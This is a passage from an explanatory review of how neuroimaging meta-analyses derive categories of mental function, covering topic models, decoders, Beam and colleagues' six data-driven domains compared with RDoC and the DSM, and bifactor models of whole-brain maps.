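ICA used no task labels. Smith and colleagues also ran it separately on scans of 36 people who had rested in the scanner for six minutes. Ten of the 20 networks from the experiments clearly matched networks among the 20 from the resting scans, with an average correlation of 0.53. The others were artefacts or harder to interpret. Because the resting people had no task, this is good evidence that the ten networks don't just reflect which experiments scientists like to run. But the matches only show which regions' activity rises and falls together, and a network that also appears at rest could still serve many different mental functions.

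Researchers use psychology's categories when they name the networks. BrainMap's curators had filed each experiment under one or more of 66 "behavioural domains". For each network, Smith and colleagues averaged the weights of the experiments in each domain, adjusting for the much larger number of experiments in some domains. The table gives some of the strongest links.

| Network | Domains with the strongest links |
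|---|---|
| Visual, at the very back of the brain | Vision, written language |
| Visual, further to the side | Vision, spatial thinking |
| Sensorimotor | Movement, bodily sensation |
| Auditory | Hearing, speech |
| Cerebellum | Movement, pain |
| Executive control | Several kinds of cognition, inhibition, emotion, pain |
| Right frontoparietal | Several kinds of cognition, pain |
| Left frontoparietal | Language |

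Most of this agrees with what neuroscientists already believed, but some links probably come from the materials used in the experiments. For example, Smith and colleagues presume that written language is linked to a visual network because participants were looking at words.

The "executive control" network comes closest to a surprising result, because its tasks have little obvious in common. Perhaps holding back a response, feeling an emotion and feeling pain all need some function that psychology has no good name for. Alternatively, the domains may be too coarse, or all these experiments may simply have demanded a lot of attention. An average over thousands of experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

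Human choices also affect the networks themselves. Smith and colleagues did not correct for some kinds of experiment being more popular than others, which they say introduces an arbitrary factor. They chose 20 networks mainly because earlier studies of the resting brain had used about that many. When they asked for 70, the sensorimotor network split into left and right halves, and the three visual networks split into eight. The networks split in almost the same way in the experiments and the resting scans, so the smaller networks are probably real too. But few psychologists would list moving the left hand and moving the right hand as two mental functions.

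### Words first, the brain afterwards

In *Discovering relations between mind, brain, and mental disorders using topic mapping* (2012), Poldrack, Mumford and colleagues fitted a topic model to the full text of 5,809 articles in the Neurosynth database. A topic model finds sets of words that tend to appear in the same articles.

The model treats each article as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with a probability for each. It assumes that every word in an article came from a two-step draw: pick a topic from the article's mixture, then pick a word from that topic. The probability of word $w$ in article $d$ is therefore

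$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_t P(w \mid t)\,P(t \mid d)$$

Suppose an article is 60% about memory and 40% about emotion, and that "recall" makes up 5% of the memory topic but only 0.5% of the emotion topic. Then "recall" should make up 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 3.2% of the article's words. Researchers have only the words, so the algorithm estimates the topics, and each article's mix of them, that would make those words most likely.

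When run on the full text of the articles, the algorithm produced many topics about scanning methods or turns of phrase. Poldrack and colleagues therefore kept only terms for the 605 mental concepts then in the Cognitive Atlas, which left 127 terms in the typical article. To choose the number of topics, they fitted the model to seven-eighths of the articles and measured how well it predicted the rest. They repeated this for every multiple of ten from 10 to 250, and 130 topics worked best. The largest topics covered common features of experiments, such as movement, emotion and working memory. Smaller topics included one for regret and surprise and another for empathy and pain.

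This is a more principled way of choosing a number than following earlier studies, but it doesn't show that there are 130 mental functions. With 10 topics, "reading", "meaning" and "comprehension" all belonged to a single language topic. With 50, each had its own topic, and these divided again as the number rose. Poldrack and colleagues concluded that there is useful information at many levels of detail.

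They used the brain activity data only after the topics were complete. For each topic and brain location, they grouped the articles by whether each one used the topic and whether it reported activity there, then counted each group. This gives the same kind of two-by-two table as the one for Broca's area, and a standard test shows whether the association is stronger than expected by chance. The results were mostly familiar. For example, an emotion topic was associated with activity in the amygdala on both sides of the brain.

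This method starts with psychology's categories. A topic can't include a function that the Atlas has no term for, and brain activity doesn't affect how words are grouped into topics. Like Neurosynth, the method also counts words without regard to context, so an article counts as using the word "emotion" even if the word appears only in a statement that the study was not about emotion.

The maps can be surprising, though. Articles that used the working-memory topic were less likely than others to report activity in the right amygdala, although several earlier studies had found activity there during working-memory tasks. Holding things in mind may suppress amygdala activity, or perhaps the result arises because working-memory researchers tend to show people letters and digits, which aren't very emotional. Poldrack and colleagues leave the question open, and recommend their method for suggesting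 hypotheses rather than confirming them.

They also built 29 topics from the names of mental disorders and clustered them by their brain maps. This gave four groups: language disorders; mood disorders, anxiety disorders and drug abuse; psychotic disorders; and autism and memory disorders. In a separate analysis, they matched disorders to mental functions, once using the brain maps and once using only the text. The groups from the brain maps tended to contain several disorders, while many of those from the text contained only one.

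If this is right, the disorders are less distinct in the brain than in the literature. But noise would also make the maps look more alike, as Poldrack and colleagues point out. Most of the articles were also about healthy adults, so an article could count towards schizophrenia even if nobody scanned for it had the disorder.

*Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, a later study in the same line of work, emphasises that a topic model can run from topics to data and back. The model also lets researchers state how likely they think each topic is before seeing any brain activity. Bayes' rule needs this prior, but informal reverse inference usually leaves it out.

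### Fitting tasks and activity together

The neuroscientist Thomas Yeo and colleagues used both kinds of data at once, with a method that Poldrack and Yarkoni describe as a more sophisticated, hierarchical topic model. The model has a layer of "cognitive components" between tasks and brain activity, fitted to best explain how the two vary together. It is based on the idea that the brain combines a limited set of basic units differently for different tasks.

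The data were 10,449 contrasts from BrainMap in 83 task categories, according to *Dissociating frontoparietal brain networks with neuroadaptive Bayesian optimization* (2018), and the model had 12 components. It estimates how likely each task is to use each component, and how likely each component is to activate each location. Together these predict where a task will produce activity:

$$P(\text{location} \mid \text{task}) = \sum_{c=1}^{12} P(\text{location} \mid c)\,P(c \mid \text{task})$$

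This has the same form as the topic model, with tasks in place of articles and brain locations in place of words. The components are better candidates for mental functions than networks or topics, because each has both a brain map and a list of the tasks that use it. The later map built from 18,155 studies also pairs brain structures with function terms.

BrainMap's 83 categories are part of the model's input, so the model can't reveal that one of them mixes two different kinds of task. But it could show that two categories with different names use the same components in the same proportions. That would be surprising, and a reason to ask whether psychologists need both names.

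At least four of the 12 components that Yeo and colleagues found are frontoparietal networks, while Smith and colleagues gave that name to only two of theirs. Both groups used BrainMap, though Yeo's had more data. A list of mental functions based on either set would therefore depend partly on the method. Using a component in new experiments can test whether it is more than a summary of old ones. The 2018 study did this with those four components as its target networks. Two of them belong to a system that many kinds of demanding task activate.

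### Predicting the task from the scan

A classifier is a program that sorts new cases into categories after training on labelled examples. In this work the examples are brain maps and the labels are tasks. Researchers train the classifier on some people and test it on others, so it can't succeed by memorising the quirks of individual brains.

In *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States*, Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009) trained classifiers to identify which of eight tasks a person was doing from their brain activity. The tasks included judging rhymes, taking risks and holding back a response. The classifiers identified the right task for 80% of new people, compared with 13% expected from guessing. Slides from the Poldrack Lab put accuracy in the main analysis at 80.8%. They also report 74.6% accuracy using only locations that were more active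 during the tasks and 50.8% using only locations that were less active, so both sets of locations carried useful information.

One of the classifiers was a neural network that passed each scan through six intermediate units before classifying it by task. The researchers clustered the tasks by their values on these units to see which ones produced similar patterns. They also tried to work back from tasks to mental functions. They wrote a table of the concepts each task involves and multiplied it by a table, taken from the network, of how strongly each task drove each unit. The result linked concepts to units.

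This step relies on someone's judgement of what each task requires, and it needs many tasks. If every task that involves speech sounds also involves reading, the multiplication gives the two concepts similar links. With only eight tasks, many concepts will overlap in this way.

A larger test used data from OpenfMRI, an archive for sharing scans from task experiments, which Poldrack, Barch and colleagues describe in *Toward open sharing of task-based fMRI data* (2013). The classifier chose among 26 contrasts, using 482 images from 338 people. Poldrack and Yarkoni report that it was right more than half the time, though the lab's prepublication slides give 47%. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

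When the researchers used ICA to compress each image to about 100 numbers, the classifier was as accurate as it was with more detail. Poldrack and Yarkoni infer that it relied mainly on the balance between large brain systems rather than on fine patterns within them. The method is therefore less likely to be able to separate two functions that use the same systems in slightly different ways.

The classifier's mistakes are more informative about mental functions than its overall score. It often confused similar tasks from different studies, which Poldrack and Yarkoni think suggests that it had learned general cognitive features of the tasks rather than details of each experiment's design. This is plausible, but it may also have confused the tasks because they used similar pictures and required similar button presses. Confusion between tasks that share no obvious materials, and that psychologists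 assign to different functions, would be better evidence that the tasks have something in common.

The human categories here are the names of the contrasts, which are given to the classifier as the correct labels, so it can't add a new category, though it can confuse the existing ones.

### Predicting the ingredients of a task

Knowing which task someone did isn't the same as knowing which mental functions they used, so Koyejo and Poldrack tried to predict the functions directly in *Decoding Cognitive Processes from Functional MRI*. People first labeled each of the 26 contrasts with the processes they thought it involved. Because one contrast often captures several processes, the classifier could give one scan several labels. Poldrack and Yarkoni report fairly high accuracy for many of the processes, especially the common ones, which had more training examples.

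*Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) applied the same idea to 30 studies, with 837 people and 196 experimental conditions. Most of its labels came from the Cognitive Paradigm Ontology, so they describe what participants saw and did.

The 2018 decoder has two layers because a classifier trained to separate one term from everything else can confuse that term with closely related ones. For example, if we train a classifier to recognise movements of the right hand, most of the counterexamples will be tasks that don't involve hands at all. The classifier will mainly learn to detect hand movements, so it will label left-hand movements as right-hand ones too. The first layer therefore contains many simple classifiers. Some compare one term with everything else, some compare closely related terms, such as faces and places, and some identify the general category. The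 second layer combines their outputs to predict whether each term applies.

The ontology supplies the list of relatives, so human categories shape this decoder's structure as well as its answers. In return, the maps are more specific. A region low on the side of the brain is more active when people recognise objects than during most other tasks, but its activity doesn't help to tell whether the object is a face, whereas activity in the nearby fusiform gyrus does. Neurosynth analyses each location separately, while this decoder analyses them together and can pick out the more informative one.

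The researchers repeatedly held out three whole studies, trained the decoder on the remaining 27, and tested it on the three. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the decoder rates a scan where a term applies higher than one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A percentage of correct answers would be misleading for rare terms, because a decoder that never predicted "left foot" would almost always be right about that term. The researchers reported a score for each term but no overall accuracy. The decoder could nearly always assign the right terms to an unfamiliar task, and it did better than two standard classifiers and Neurosynth.

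The decoder's clearest failure was on looking at digits, which it predicted poorly and couldn't link to any sensible region. The researchers attribute this to their data, which didn't suit that term. A failed prediction might therefore mean that a category is a bad one, or only that the database has too few good examples of it.

Successful prediction is also limited as evidence for a set of categories. The 19 terms in the analysis are mostly ones like "visual", "faces" and "right hand", and the most obviously cognitive are "calculation" and "language". The database had too little variety to cover higher-level functions. A decoder could probably also learn an absurd category such as "looking at faces or moving the left foot", since both halves produce distinctive activity. To show that a set of categories is good, researchers would have to compare it with a rival set. The study suggests using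 decoding for this comparison but doesn't test the idea.

Two of its maps suggest that when the list of terms omits a function, the decoder can attribute that function's activity to a related term. The decoder linked faces to the amygdala, possibly because faces stir emotions and the list had no term for emotion. It linked calculation to a part of the cerebellum that earlier work had connected with working memory, which was also missing from the list. An unexpected region in a map like this could therefore be a discovery about the named function or evidence that the ontology is missing a function.

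The decoder also did better on new people from studies it had trained on than on new studies, so part of what it learned was specific to particular experiments. *Quantitative models reveal the organization of diverse cognitive functions in the brain* (2020) avoided differences between laboratories by having the same six people do more than 100 tasks. The researchers then clustered the tasks by the brain activity they produced, much as in the toy table, but with an algorithm that builds a tree of nested groups. The largest of the six clusters they described contained visual, auditory and movement tasks, and others contained tasks involving language, memory, or introspection, such as imagining the future. These are familiar categories, but the researchers had chosen the tasks, and they also chose the number of clusters by looking at the tree.

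## What categories emerge from 18,155 brain imaging studies?

The topic models in the previous section grouped words before using any brain data. In *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021), Beam, Potts and colleagues instead grouped brain structures first, using the words in articles that report activity in them, and then chose the words that best described each group. Each resulting "domain" pairs a set of brain structures with a list of terms for mental functions. They call the set of structures a circuit, although they didn't trace any connections between the structures.

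Poldrack was one of the four authors. Because the method uses both words and brain data to define every domain, it is closer to what he and Yarkoni wanted than a purely statistical division of the brain.

### Articles, words and brain structures

The data came from 18,155 articles published over about 25 years. Neurosynth supplied 12,676 of them and BrainMap 3,346, and software extracted the coordinates from another 2,133. In a random sample of 250 articles, 88% used fMRI.

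The articles report 605,292 coordinates of brain activity. Beam and colleagues matched each one to an atlas that divides the brain's grey matter into 118 structures. Because brains differ, the atlas gives the probability that a coordinate lies in each structure, so one coordinate can match several. The researchers kept every structure with a probability above zero, but counted each structure only once per article. This gave 625,714 links between articles and structures, an average of about 34 per article, or nearly 30% of the atlas. The links therefore show only very roughly where each experiment found activity.

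The list of 1,683 terms came from public sources, including the Cognitive Atlas and BrainMap's list of categories. It excludes the names of brain structures, since "amygdala" would obviously go with activity in the amygdala. It includes functions such as "emotional memory", things people look at, such as "face", and tasks such as "face identification task". The Cognitive Atlas separates concepts from tasks, but this list does not, so a domain can contain both a function and a task that psychologists use to measure it.

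An article counts as using a term if the term appears anywhere in its text. To check whether these terms reflected what the experiments were about, the researchers compared them with the labels that BrainMap's curators had assigned by hand. In about 90% of the articles they could check, the terms and labels were closer in meaning than chance would predict. This test is easy to pass, so it rules out only a gross failure.

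The researchers then split the articles at random. They used 70% (12,708) to build the domains and 20% (3,631) to choose settings such as the length of each list. They kept the last 10% (1,816) for the final comparison with other frameworks, because any framework will look good on the articles used to build it.

### From counts to domains

The algorithm starts from a table with 118 rows, one for each brain structure, and 1,683 columns, one for each term. Each cell holds the number of articles that both use the term and report activity in the structure. Because the rows are brain structures rather than tasks, as they were in the earlier toy example, the clusters will be groups of structures, with mental functions used to describe them.

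Raw counts would be misleading. "Memory" appears in so many articles that it would have a high count for almost every structure. The researchers therefore replaced each count with its pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a term and a structure occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(t,s) = \log_2 \frac{p(t,s)}{p(t)\,p(s)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of articles that use term $t$, $p(s)$ is the share that report activity in structure $s$, and $p(t,s)$ is the share that do both. If the term and the structure were independent, $p(t,s)$ would equal $p(t)\,p(s)$ and the PMI would be zero. With a base-2 logarithm, a PMI of 1 means they occur together twice as often as expected by chance, and a PMI of 2 means four times as often. Another base would rescale every value by the same factor and leave the clusters unchanged.

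Suppose there are 10,000 articles, and 500 of them report activity in some structure. The table gives invented figures for three terms.

| Articles using the term | Articles with both, by chance | Articles with both, observed | PMI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 3.32 | 0.21 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 300 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.32 | 0.07 |

The term that appears in 4,000 articles shares six times as many articles with the structure as the term that appears in 100. But its PMI is much lower, because it appears with the structure only 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, compared with ten times for the rarer term. PMI is therefore higher for terms that are specific to a structure, which makes it useful for telling structures apart.

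The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers gave a PMI of zero to any pair that never occurred together. This treats such pairs as unrelated, which is sensible for rare terms, since a term that appears in only three articles could easily never occur with a given structure just by chance.

Next, they ran k-means on the 118 structures, once for each k from 2 to 50. Two structures tend to fall in the same circuit if the same terms are unusually common in articles about each.

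PMI is less useful for describing a circuit once the algorithm has found it. For the left amygdala, none of the 25 terms with the highest PMI appeared in more than 0.2% of the articles. The last row of the table shows how this happens. A term in 10 articles, 5 of which report the structure, has the same PMI as the term in 100, though there is much less evidence for it.

The researchers therefore switched to correlation to assign terms to circuits. For each article, they calculated the fraction of the circuit's structures with reported activity. They then measured how strongly this fraction correlated, across articles, with the use of a given term. In the invented example, the term in 4,000 articles has a higher correlation than the term in 10. The terms most strongly correlated with the circuit containing the left amygdala were "fear", "emotion" and "memory", each of which appears in more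 than a tenth of the articles.

Each circuit started with a list of its 25 best terms, which the researchers then shortened. They trained simple classifiers to use an article's terms to predict which structures it would report (forward inference), and to use its structures to predict which terms it would contain (reverse inference). They tried every list length from 5 to 25 and, for each circuit, kept the one with the best average score on the 20% of articles set aside for choosing settings. The score was the area under the ROC curve, as it was for the 2018 decoder.

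Finally, the algorithm named each domain after the term most strongly tied to the others on its list. This avoids the problem of nameless clusters that Pitarch and colleagues raised about the Gene Ontology. But a one-word name can hide much of a domain's content. The domain called "memory", for example, also covers a good deal of emotion.

### Why six domains?

The researchers judged each value of k by three measures. One is reproducibility, which is how well a domain's terms and brain structures predict each other in articles that the algorithm didn't use to build the domain.

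The other measures, modularity and generalizability, depend on how closely an article resembles a domain. The researchers listed the terms and structures in each, then calculated the Dice similarity, which is twice the number of shared entries divided by the combined length of the two lists. If a domain has 30 entries, an article has 50 and they share 20, the similarity is 2 × 20 / 80 = 0.5. The researchers assigned each article to the domain it resembled most.

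Modularity is the average distance between articles in different domains divided by the average distance between articles in the same domain, where distance is one minus Dice similarity. A ratio above 1 means that articles are, on average, more similar to others in their own domain than to those in other domains. Generalizability is the average similarity between a domain and its own articles, so a high score means that the domain summarizes individual studies well.

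Every number of domains (k) from 2 to 50 did better than shuffled data on all three measures. When the researchers combined the measures, the best values were 6, 8 and 22. They used 6 for the rest of the study because it was the smallest of these and reproducibility had roughly levelled off by then. Six domains are also easier to interpret than 22, and simpler to compare with RDoC, which also has six. One drawback was that modularity was at a low point at 6. Beam and colleagues say that no number of domains is "optimal", and that the best choice depends on the intended use.

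Stanford HAI's *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding How the Brain Works* (2022) lists the six domains as memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Vision and language are familiar categories, and the structures associated with language kept much the same terms whatever the value of k. The table describes the other four domains.

| Domain | Main brain structures | Notable content |
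|---|---|---|
| Memory | The amygdala and nearby parts of the temporal lobes | Memory together with pleasant and unpleasant feelings and arousal |
| Reward | The inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the nucleus accumbens | Reward and some emotional processes |
| Cognition | Includes the insula and the cingulate cortex | Control of thought, noticing what matters, and emotion |
| Manipulation | Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes | Perceiving a stimulus and responding to it |

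Psychologists have long separated the processing of a stimulus from the choice of a response, so the manipulation domain is unexpected. However, it may be an artifact of the methods. In most experiments people see something and respond to it moments later, and fMRI is too slow to separate the two reliably. Attaching terms and coordinates to whole articles makes them even harder to separate.

The most widely discussed result is that emotion has no domain of its own. Beam told the science writer Grace Huckins that there was no real reason for emotion and cognition to be separate processes (*A New Way to Slice Up the Brain—and the Mind*). Beam and colleagues connect the result with the theory of constructed emotion, in which emotions are not fixed categories with their own brain circuits.

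At k = 8, one of the three best values of k, the memory domain splits into a memory domain centred on the hippocampus and an emotion domain centred on the amygdala. The lack of an emotion domain is therefore mostly a result of choosing k = 6. Emotion and memory do seem to have more similar associations than, say, vision and language, because they separate at a higher k. Some of this similarity could arise because the amygdala and hippocampus are neighbours, so a coordinate near their border can count for both.

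At k = 22, the memory domain from k = 8 divides again, into domains for encoding, recall, semantic memory (facts) and episodic memory (events). This looks like a proper hierarchy, which counts in the method's favour because k-means ran separately for each k and nothing forced the smaller clusters to fit inside the larger ones. The researchers linked the levels afterwards, using Dice similarity.

Encoding and recall are stages of remembering, but semantic and episodic memory are kinds of memory. An ontology would use "part of" for the stages and "is a" for the kinds. The clusters give all four the same position, so someone would have to add those relations by hand.

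### The two expert frameworks

Psychiatrists diagnose mental disorders using the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which defines them by their symptoms. This gives clinicians a common language, but many patients meet the criteria for several disorders, and two people with the same diagnosis may have different biological problems. *Mapping Research Domain Criteria using a transdiagnostic mini-RDoC assessment in mental disorders* describes a more basic criticism, that symptom-based categories don't match the causes of disorders or the markers that biological psychiatrists find.

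The US National Institute of Mental Health launched RDoC in 2010 to encourage research on basic mental functions that cut across diagnoses. Experts chose its domains from their reading of the scientific literature. There are now six:

- negative valence systems, for responding to threats with emotions such as fear;
- positive valence systems, for pursuing goals and rewards;
- cognitive systems, including attention, perception, language and working memory;
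- social processes;
- arousal and regulatory systems, which include sleep and wakefulness;
- sensorimotor systems.

RDoC lists mental functions, so it is a natural alternative to the six data-driven domains. The DSM is a less obvious alternative because it lists disorders, such as depression and schizophrenia, rather than functions. Beam and colleagues included it because they also wanted to know whether psychiatric categories match brain imaging findings.

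To compare the frameworks, the researchers had to translate RDoC and the DSM into the vocabulary of imaging articles. They used software that represents each term as 100 numbers, so that terms used in similar contexts get similar numbers. For each official domain, they averaged the numbers for its words and searched for the terms closest to that average. This produced a list of 5 to 25 terms for each of RDoC's six domains and for each of nine DSM groups, such as depressive, anxiety and psychotic disorders. They then used PMI to link each list to brain structures. The results below apply to these translations, and another translation could score differently.

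### How much better were the data-driven domains?

The table gives the advantage of the six data-driven domains over each expert framework. Beam and colleagues report the differences as 99.9% confidence intervals. The figures for modularity and generalizability come from the 30% of articles not used to build the domains, and those for reproducibility from the final 10%.

| Measure | Advantage over RDoC | Advantage over the DSM |
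|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility, predicting terms from structures | 0.019 to 0.073 | 0.032 to 0.111 |
| Reproducibility, predicting structures from terms | 0.020 to 0.049 | 0.055 to 0.091 |
| Modularity | 0.031 to 0.044 | None reported |
| Generalizability | None reported | 0.051 to 0.179 |

These differences are real but modest. If a classifier had to pick from brain data which of two articles uses a domain's terms more than average, it would get about 2 to 7 more pairs right out of 100 with the data-driven domains than with RDoC's. When the researchers replaced the simple classifiers with neural networks, this advantage was no longer clear at the 99.9% level, though it was at 99%.

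Every data-driven domain and every RDoC domain did better than chance at predicting terms from brain structures, but the DSM's group of psychotic disorders did not. The brain data in an article did not reliably predict whether the article was about psychosis.

RDoC's modularity was 0.029 to 0.045 lower than the DSM's, which the researchers hadn't expected. This means the old diagnostic categories divided the literature into more distinct groups than the framework meant to improve on them. The number of domains may explain some of the gap, because modularity tends to rise with more domains. Going from six data-driven domains to nine raised it by 0.009 to 0.024, which is probably too little to explain the whole gap. With nine domains, the data-driven framework also had higher modularity than the DSM.

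The design of the reproducibility test favours the data-driven domains. The researchers chose the length of each data-driven list to maximise prediction between words and brain structures, then used the same kind of prediction to judge the frameworks. They chose the RDoC and DSM lists for similarity of meaning. Testing on new articles guards against overfitting to the old ones but doesn't remove this advantage.

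The final test also used all 118 structures for every framework, instead of each domain's own circuit, so it compared only the frameworks' lists of words. The result is good evidence that brain data can help choose terms that correspond to brain activity, but it provides little evidence about whether the six circuits are the right ones.

Beam and colleagues think RDoC may divide negative valence, positive valence and arousal too finely, because all three domains have strong links to the amygdala and the inner surface of the frontal lobes. They also think the negative valence domain is too broad, because it combines elements of memory, reward and cognition.

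The researchers raise an objection to merging positive and negative feelings. Recordings from rodent amygdalas show separate groups of neurons for each, and fMRI is too coarse to distinguish such groups. They reply that there is no contradiction, since two functions can be similar at the scale of six domains and different at the scale of neurons. That seems correct, but it undermines the argument for merging them, because if functions with separate neurons can look alike in fMRI, similar scans are weak evidence that two functions are one.

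### How much comes from psychology's vocabulary?

All the terms come from existing lists, one of which is RDoC itself. Like the topic models, the algorithm can therefore regroup psychology's terms but can't add new ones.

The articles add further biases. Researchers tend to study functions that psychologists have already named, and to treat them as real because they have names, which philosophers call reification. They also often look for activity only in regions where they expect it. Beam and colleagues expect these biases to affect both the words and the coordinates, but argue that experts on a committee have the same biases, and that a computer can at least take account of thousands of articles where a person would select a few. They also argue that using words and brain data together keeps either from dominating.

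The point about selection is convincing, but the one about combining the data is weaker because the words and coordinates come from the same experiments. In *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, Gessell (2021) imagines a researcher who, much like Poldrack's phrenologists with a scanner, has little trouble finding brain activity for Immanuel Kant's mental faculties. If thousands of laboratories had followed his example, the algorithm would have produced domains made of Kant's faculties, and those domains might have been quite reproducible.

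The articles' wording may also be an unreliable record of what the scans showed. In her doctoral thesis, *A data-driven ontology of brain function* (2020), Beam measured discrepancies between articles' texts and their coordinates. She concluded that incentives to publish influence how neuroscientists interpret their data.

To find out what the brain data contributed, Beam and colleagues built another six-domain framework from the words alone. They clustered terms that tend to appear in the same articles, and only afterwards linked each cluster to the brain. This framework had domains for emotion and for inference, but none for reward or manipulation. It was more similar to RDoC than the first one was, by 0.022 to 0.098 on the Dice scale, and slightly more similar to the DSM. They conclude that the brain data made the domains less similar to the expert frameworks.

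This valuable check makes it hard to argue that the brain data had no effect. But the two versions differed in other ways too. For the words-only version, the researchers chose the length of the lists by similarity of meaning and found the circuits with PMI, just as they had for RDoC. These shared steps could explain some of its extra similarity to RDoC. A framework can also differ from RDoC without being better. Putting the words-only framework through the same three tests would be more informative, because if it did equally well, the brain data would have changed the categories without improving them.

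### Circuits that can't overlap

K-means puts every brain structure in exactly one cluster, so it assumes that each structure serves one set of related functions. Beam and colleagues acknowledge that this is doubtful, especially for the insula and the anterior cingulate, which are active in a wide range of tasks. The model by Yeo and colleagues, which readers can explore in MIT CSAIL's *Interacting with an estimated cognitive ontology*, doesn't need this assumption.

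The assumption matters for one of the study's more striking claims. Beam told Stanford HAI that if the insula and cingulate support both cognition and emotion, this contradicts the idea in psychology that the two are separate. But a region that helps with many different tasks would also be associated with both cognitive and emotional terms. The overlap could mean that cognition and emotion are one function, or just that both use the same general-purpose regions.

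PMI may make this worse. A term and a structure can't occur together in more articles than the term appears in, so their PMI can't exceed $\log_2(1/p(s))$, where $p(s)$ is the share of articles that report the structure. The limit is 4.32 for a structure reported in 5% of articles, but 0.32 for one reported in 80%. Structures reported in nearly all articles therefore can't have strong positive links to any term, and k-means might group them for that reason. The "cognition" domain could then be partly a collection of the brain's most frequently reported regions.

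Allowing overlap wouldn't settle how many domains there should be. *How to build a cognitive ontology* describes an argument by the philosophers Francken, Slors and Craver that no level of abstraction is uniquely correct for describing a mechanism in the brain. Two mechanisms can differ in detail but be the same in outline, and the brain doesn't determine which description to use. On this view, the choice between 6, 8 and 22 domains depends partly on what we want to explain. Beam and colleagues say much the same about k, the number of domains, and they publish the results for every value from 2 to 50 so that readers can choose.

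### Uses since publication

Turner and Turner (2021) welcomed the study in *Re-conceptualizing domains in neuroscience, hopes and utopias aside*, published in the same journal. They wrote that describing mental processes without reference to the brain had produced concepts that don't match how the brain works, and they saw the new framework as a disruptive alternative. Beam was more cautious and told Huckins, "Let's take this as a hypothesis."

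For her thesis, Beam had already scored the notes from more than 20 million healthcare visits by how similar their language was to each domain. The scores predicted later psychiatric prescriptions, hospital visits and deaths better than diagnoses did. But frameworks that other researchers had designed for psychiatry performed about as well, so the benefit may come from scoring the notes this way rather than from these particular domains. A set of graded scores carries more information than a yes-or-no diagnosis.

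Researchers still use RDoC. In 2026, *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide* used a language model to score death records on RDoC domains, and *Alignment of natural language processing-derived RDoC scores with depression, anhedonia, and anxiety* scored psychiatric records using lists of RDoC terms. The term-list method counts "no evidence of mania" as a mention of mania. Beam's imaging study and the topic models have the same weakness.

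Data-driven methods can give very different categories when they start from different data. *Exploring the latent structure of behavior using the Human Connectome Project's data* (2023) used people's test results and questionnaires, and found four factors: mental health, cognition, processing speed and substance use. Only "cognition" shares its name with one of Beam's domains. The two lists don't really conflict, since factors like these describe how people differ from one another, while the domains describe which words go with which parts of the brain.

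Lists of peak coordinates are also a poor substitute for complete brain maps. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* later tested RDoC on whole-brain maps and came to the same conclusion, that the framework needs revision.

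## Do whole-brain scans support the domains that experts defined?

Beam and colleagues worked only from the words and peak coordinates in articles. Peaks don't show how far activity spread, or what happened in regions that fell just short of the statistical threshold. A whole-brain activation map has a value for every location. It also belongs to a single task, so researchers don't have to guess which of an article's words go with which peaks. If RDoC's experts chose good domains, tasks from the same domain should produce similar maps.

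Quah and colleagues tested this in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (*Nature Communications*, January 2025), using 84 maps from 19 studies with 6,192 healthy participants. Each map averages data from a group of people, so the effective sample is 84 maps. That is far fewer than Beam's 18,155 articles, though the measurements are much better.

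### Choosing the maps

Each map compares a task with a resting or neutral baseline, not with another version of the task. The researchers wanted to keep the activity that tasks have in common, which the usual subtraction between two conditions would remove. The drawback is that a map of a working-memory task also includes activity from looking at the screen and pressing the button.

The researchers assigned each map to an RDoC domain by comparing the task's description with RDoC's definitions. About 70% of the maps fell under cognitive systems, so they picked a more balanced set of 37 to build their models: 15 for cognitive systems, seven for positive valence, six for social processes, five for negative valence and four for sensorimotor systems. No map suited the sixth domain, arousal and regulation, so the study can't test it. They also left out tasks that strongly involved several domains,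 which favors RDoC because those tasks are the hardest to classify under it.

The other 47 maps were kept for testing. They add new tasks but hardly any new people, because the first 37 maps already include data from 6,119 of the 6,192 participants.

### The bifactor model

The researchers averaged each map within 347 brain regions, then used factor analysis to find maps that are high and low in the same regions. Their main model is a bifactor model, in which each map can draw on one general factor shared by all the maps and on specific factors shared by only some of them:

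$$x_{iv} = a_i\,g_v + \sum_k b_{ik}\,f_{kv} + e_{iv}$$

Here $x_{iv}$ is the activity of map $i$ in region $v$, $g_v$ is the general factor's value in that region, and $f_{kv}$ is the value of specific factor $k$. The loadings $a_i$ and $b_{ik}$ measure how strongly the map depends on the general factor and on each specific factor, and $e_{iv}$ is the activity the factors don't explain. The model requires the general factor to be uncorrelated with the specific ones so that shared activity isn't counted twice.

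The loadings predict how similar any two maps should be. Suppose two working-memory maps each load 0.6 on the general factor and 0.5 on the same specific factor. If all the variables are standardised, their correlation should be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.61. A reward map that loads 0.6 on the general factor but has an unrelated specific factor should correlate with each of them at 0.36. The 37 maps form 666 pairs, and a model fits well if its predicted correlations for these pairs are close to the real ones.

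The RDoC version has five specific factors, one for each domain, and each map can load only on the one for its own domain. For the data-driven version, the researchers first ran an exploratory analysis without domain labels. They kept the eight factors that explained more variation than factors from random data would, and assigned a map to a factor if its loading was at least 0.4 in either direction. They fitted both versions with and without a general factor.

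### How well did the models fit?

The study's 2024 preprint gives the scores. RMSEA measures the error in the predicted relationships, adjusted for the model's complexity, so a lower score is better. CFI measures improvement over a model in which all the maps are unrelated, and a perfect score is 1. AIC rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and a lower score is better.

| Model | RMSEA | CFI | AIC |
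|---|---|---|---|
| RDoC domains | 0.218 | 0.495 | 26,530 |
| RDoC domains and a general factor | 0.202 | 0.582 | 24,781 |
| Data-driven factors | 0.214 | 0.590 | 21,662 |
| Data-driven factors and a general factor | 0.190 | 0.633 | 23,770 |

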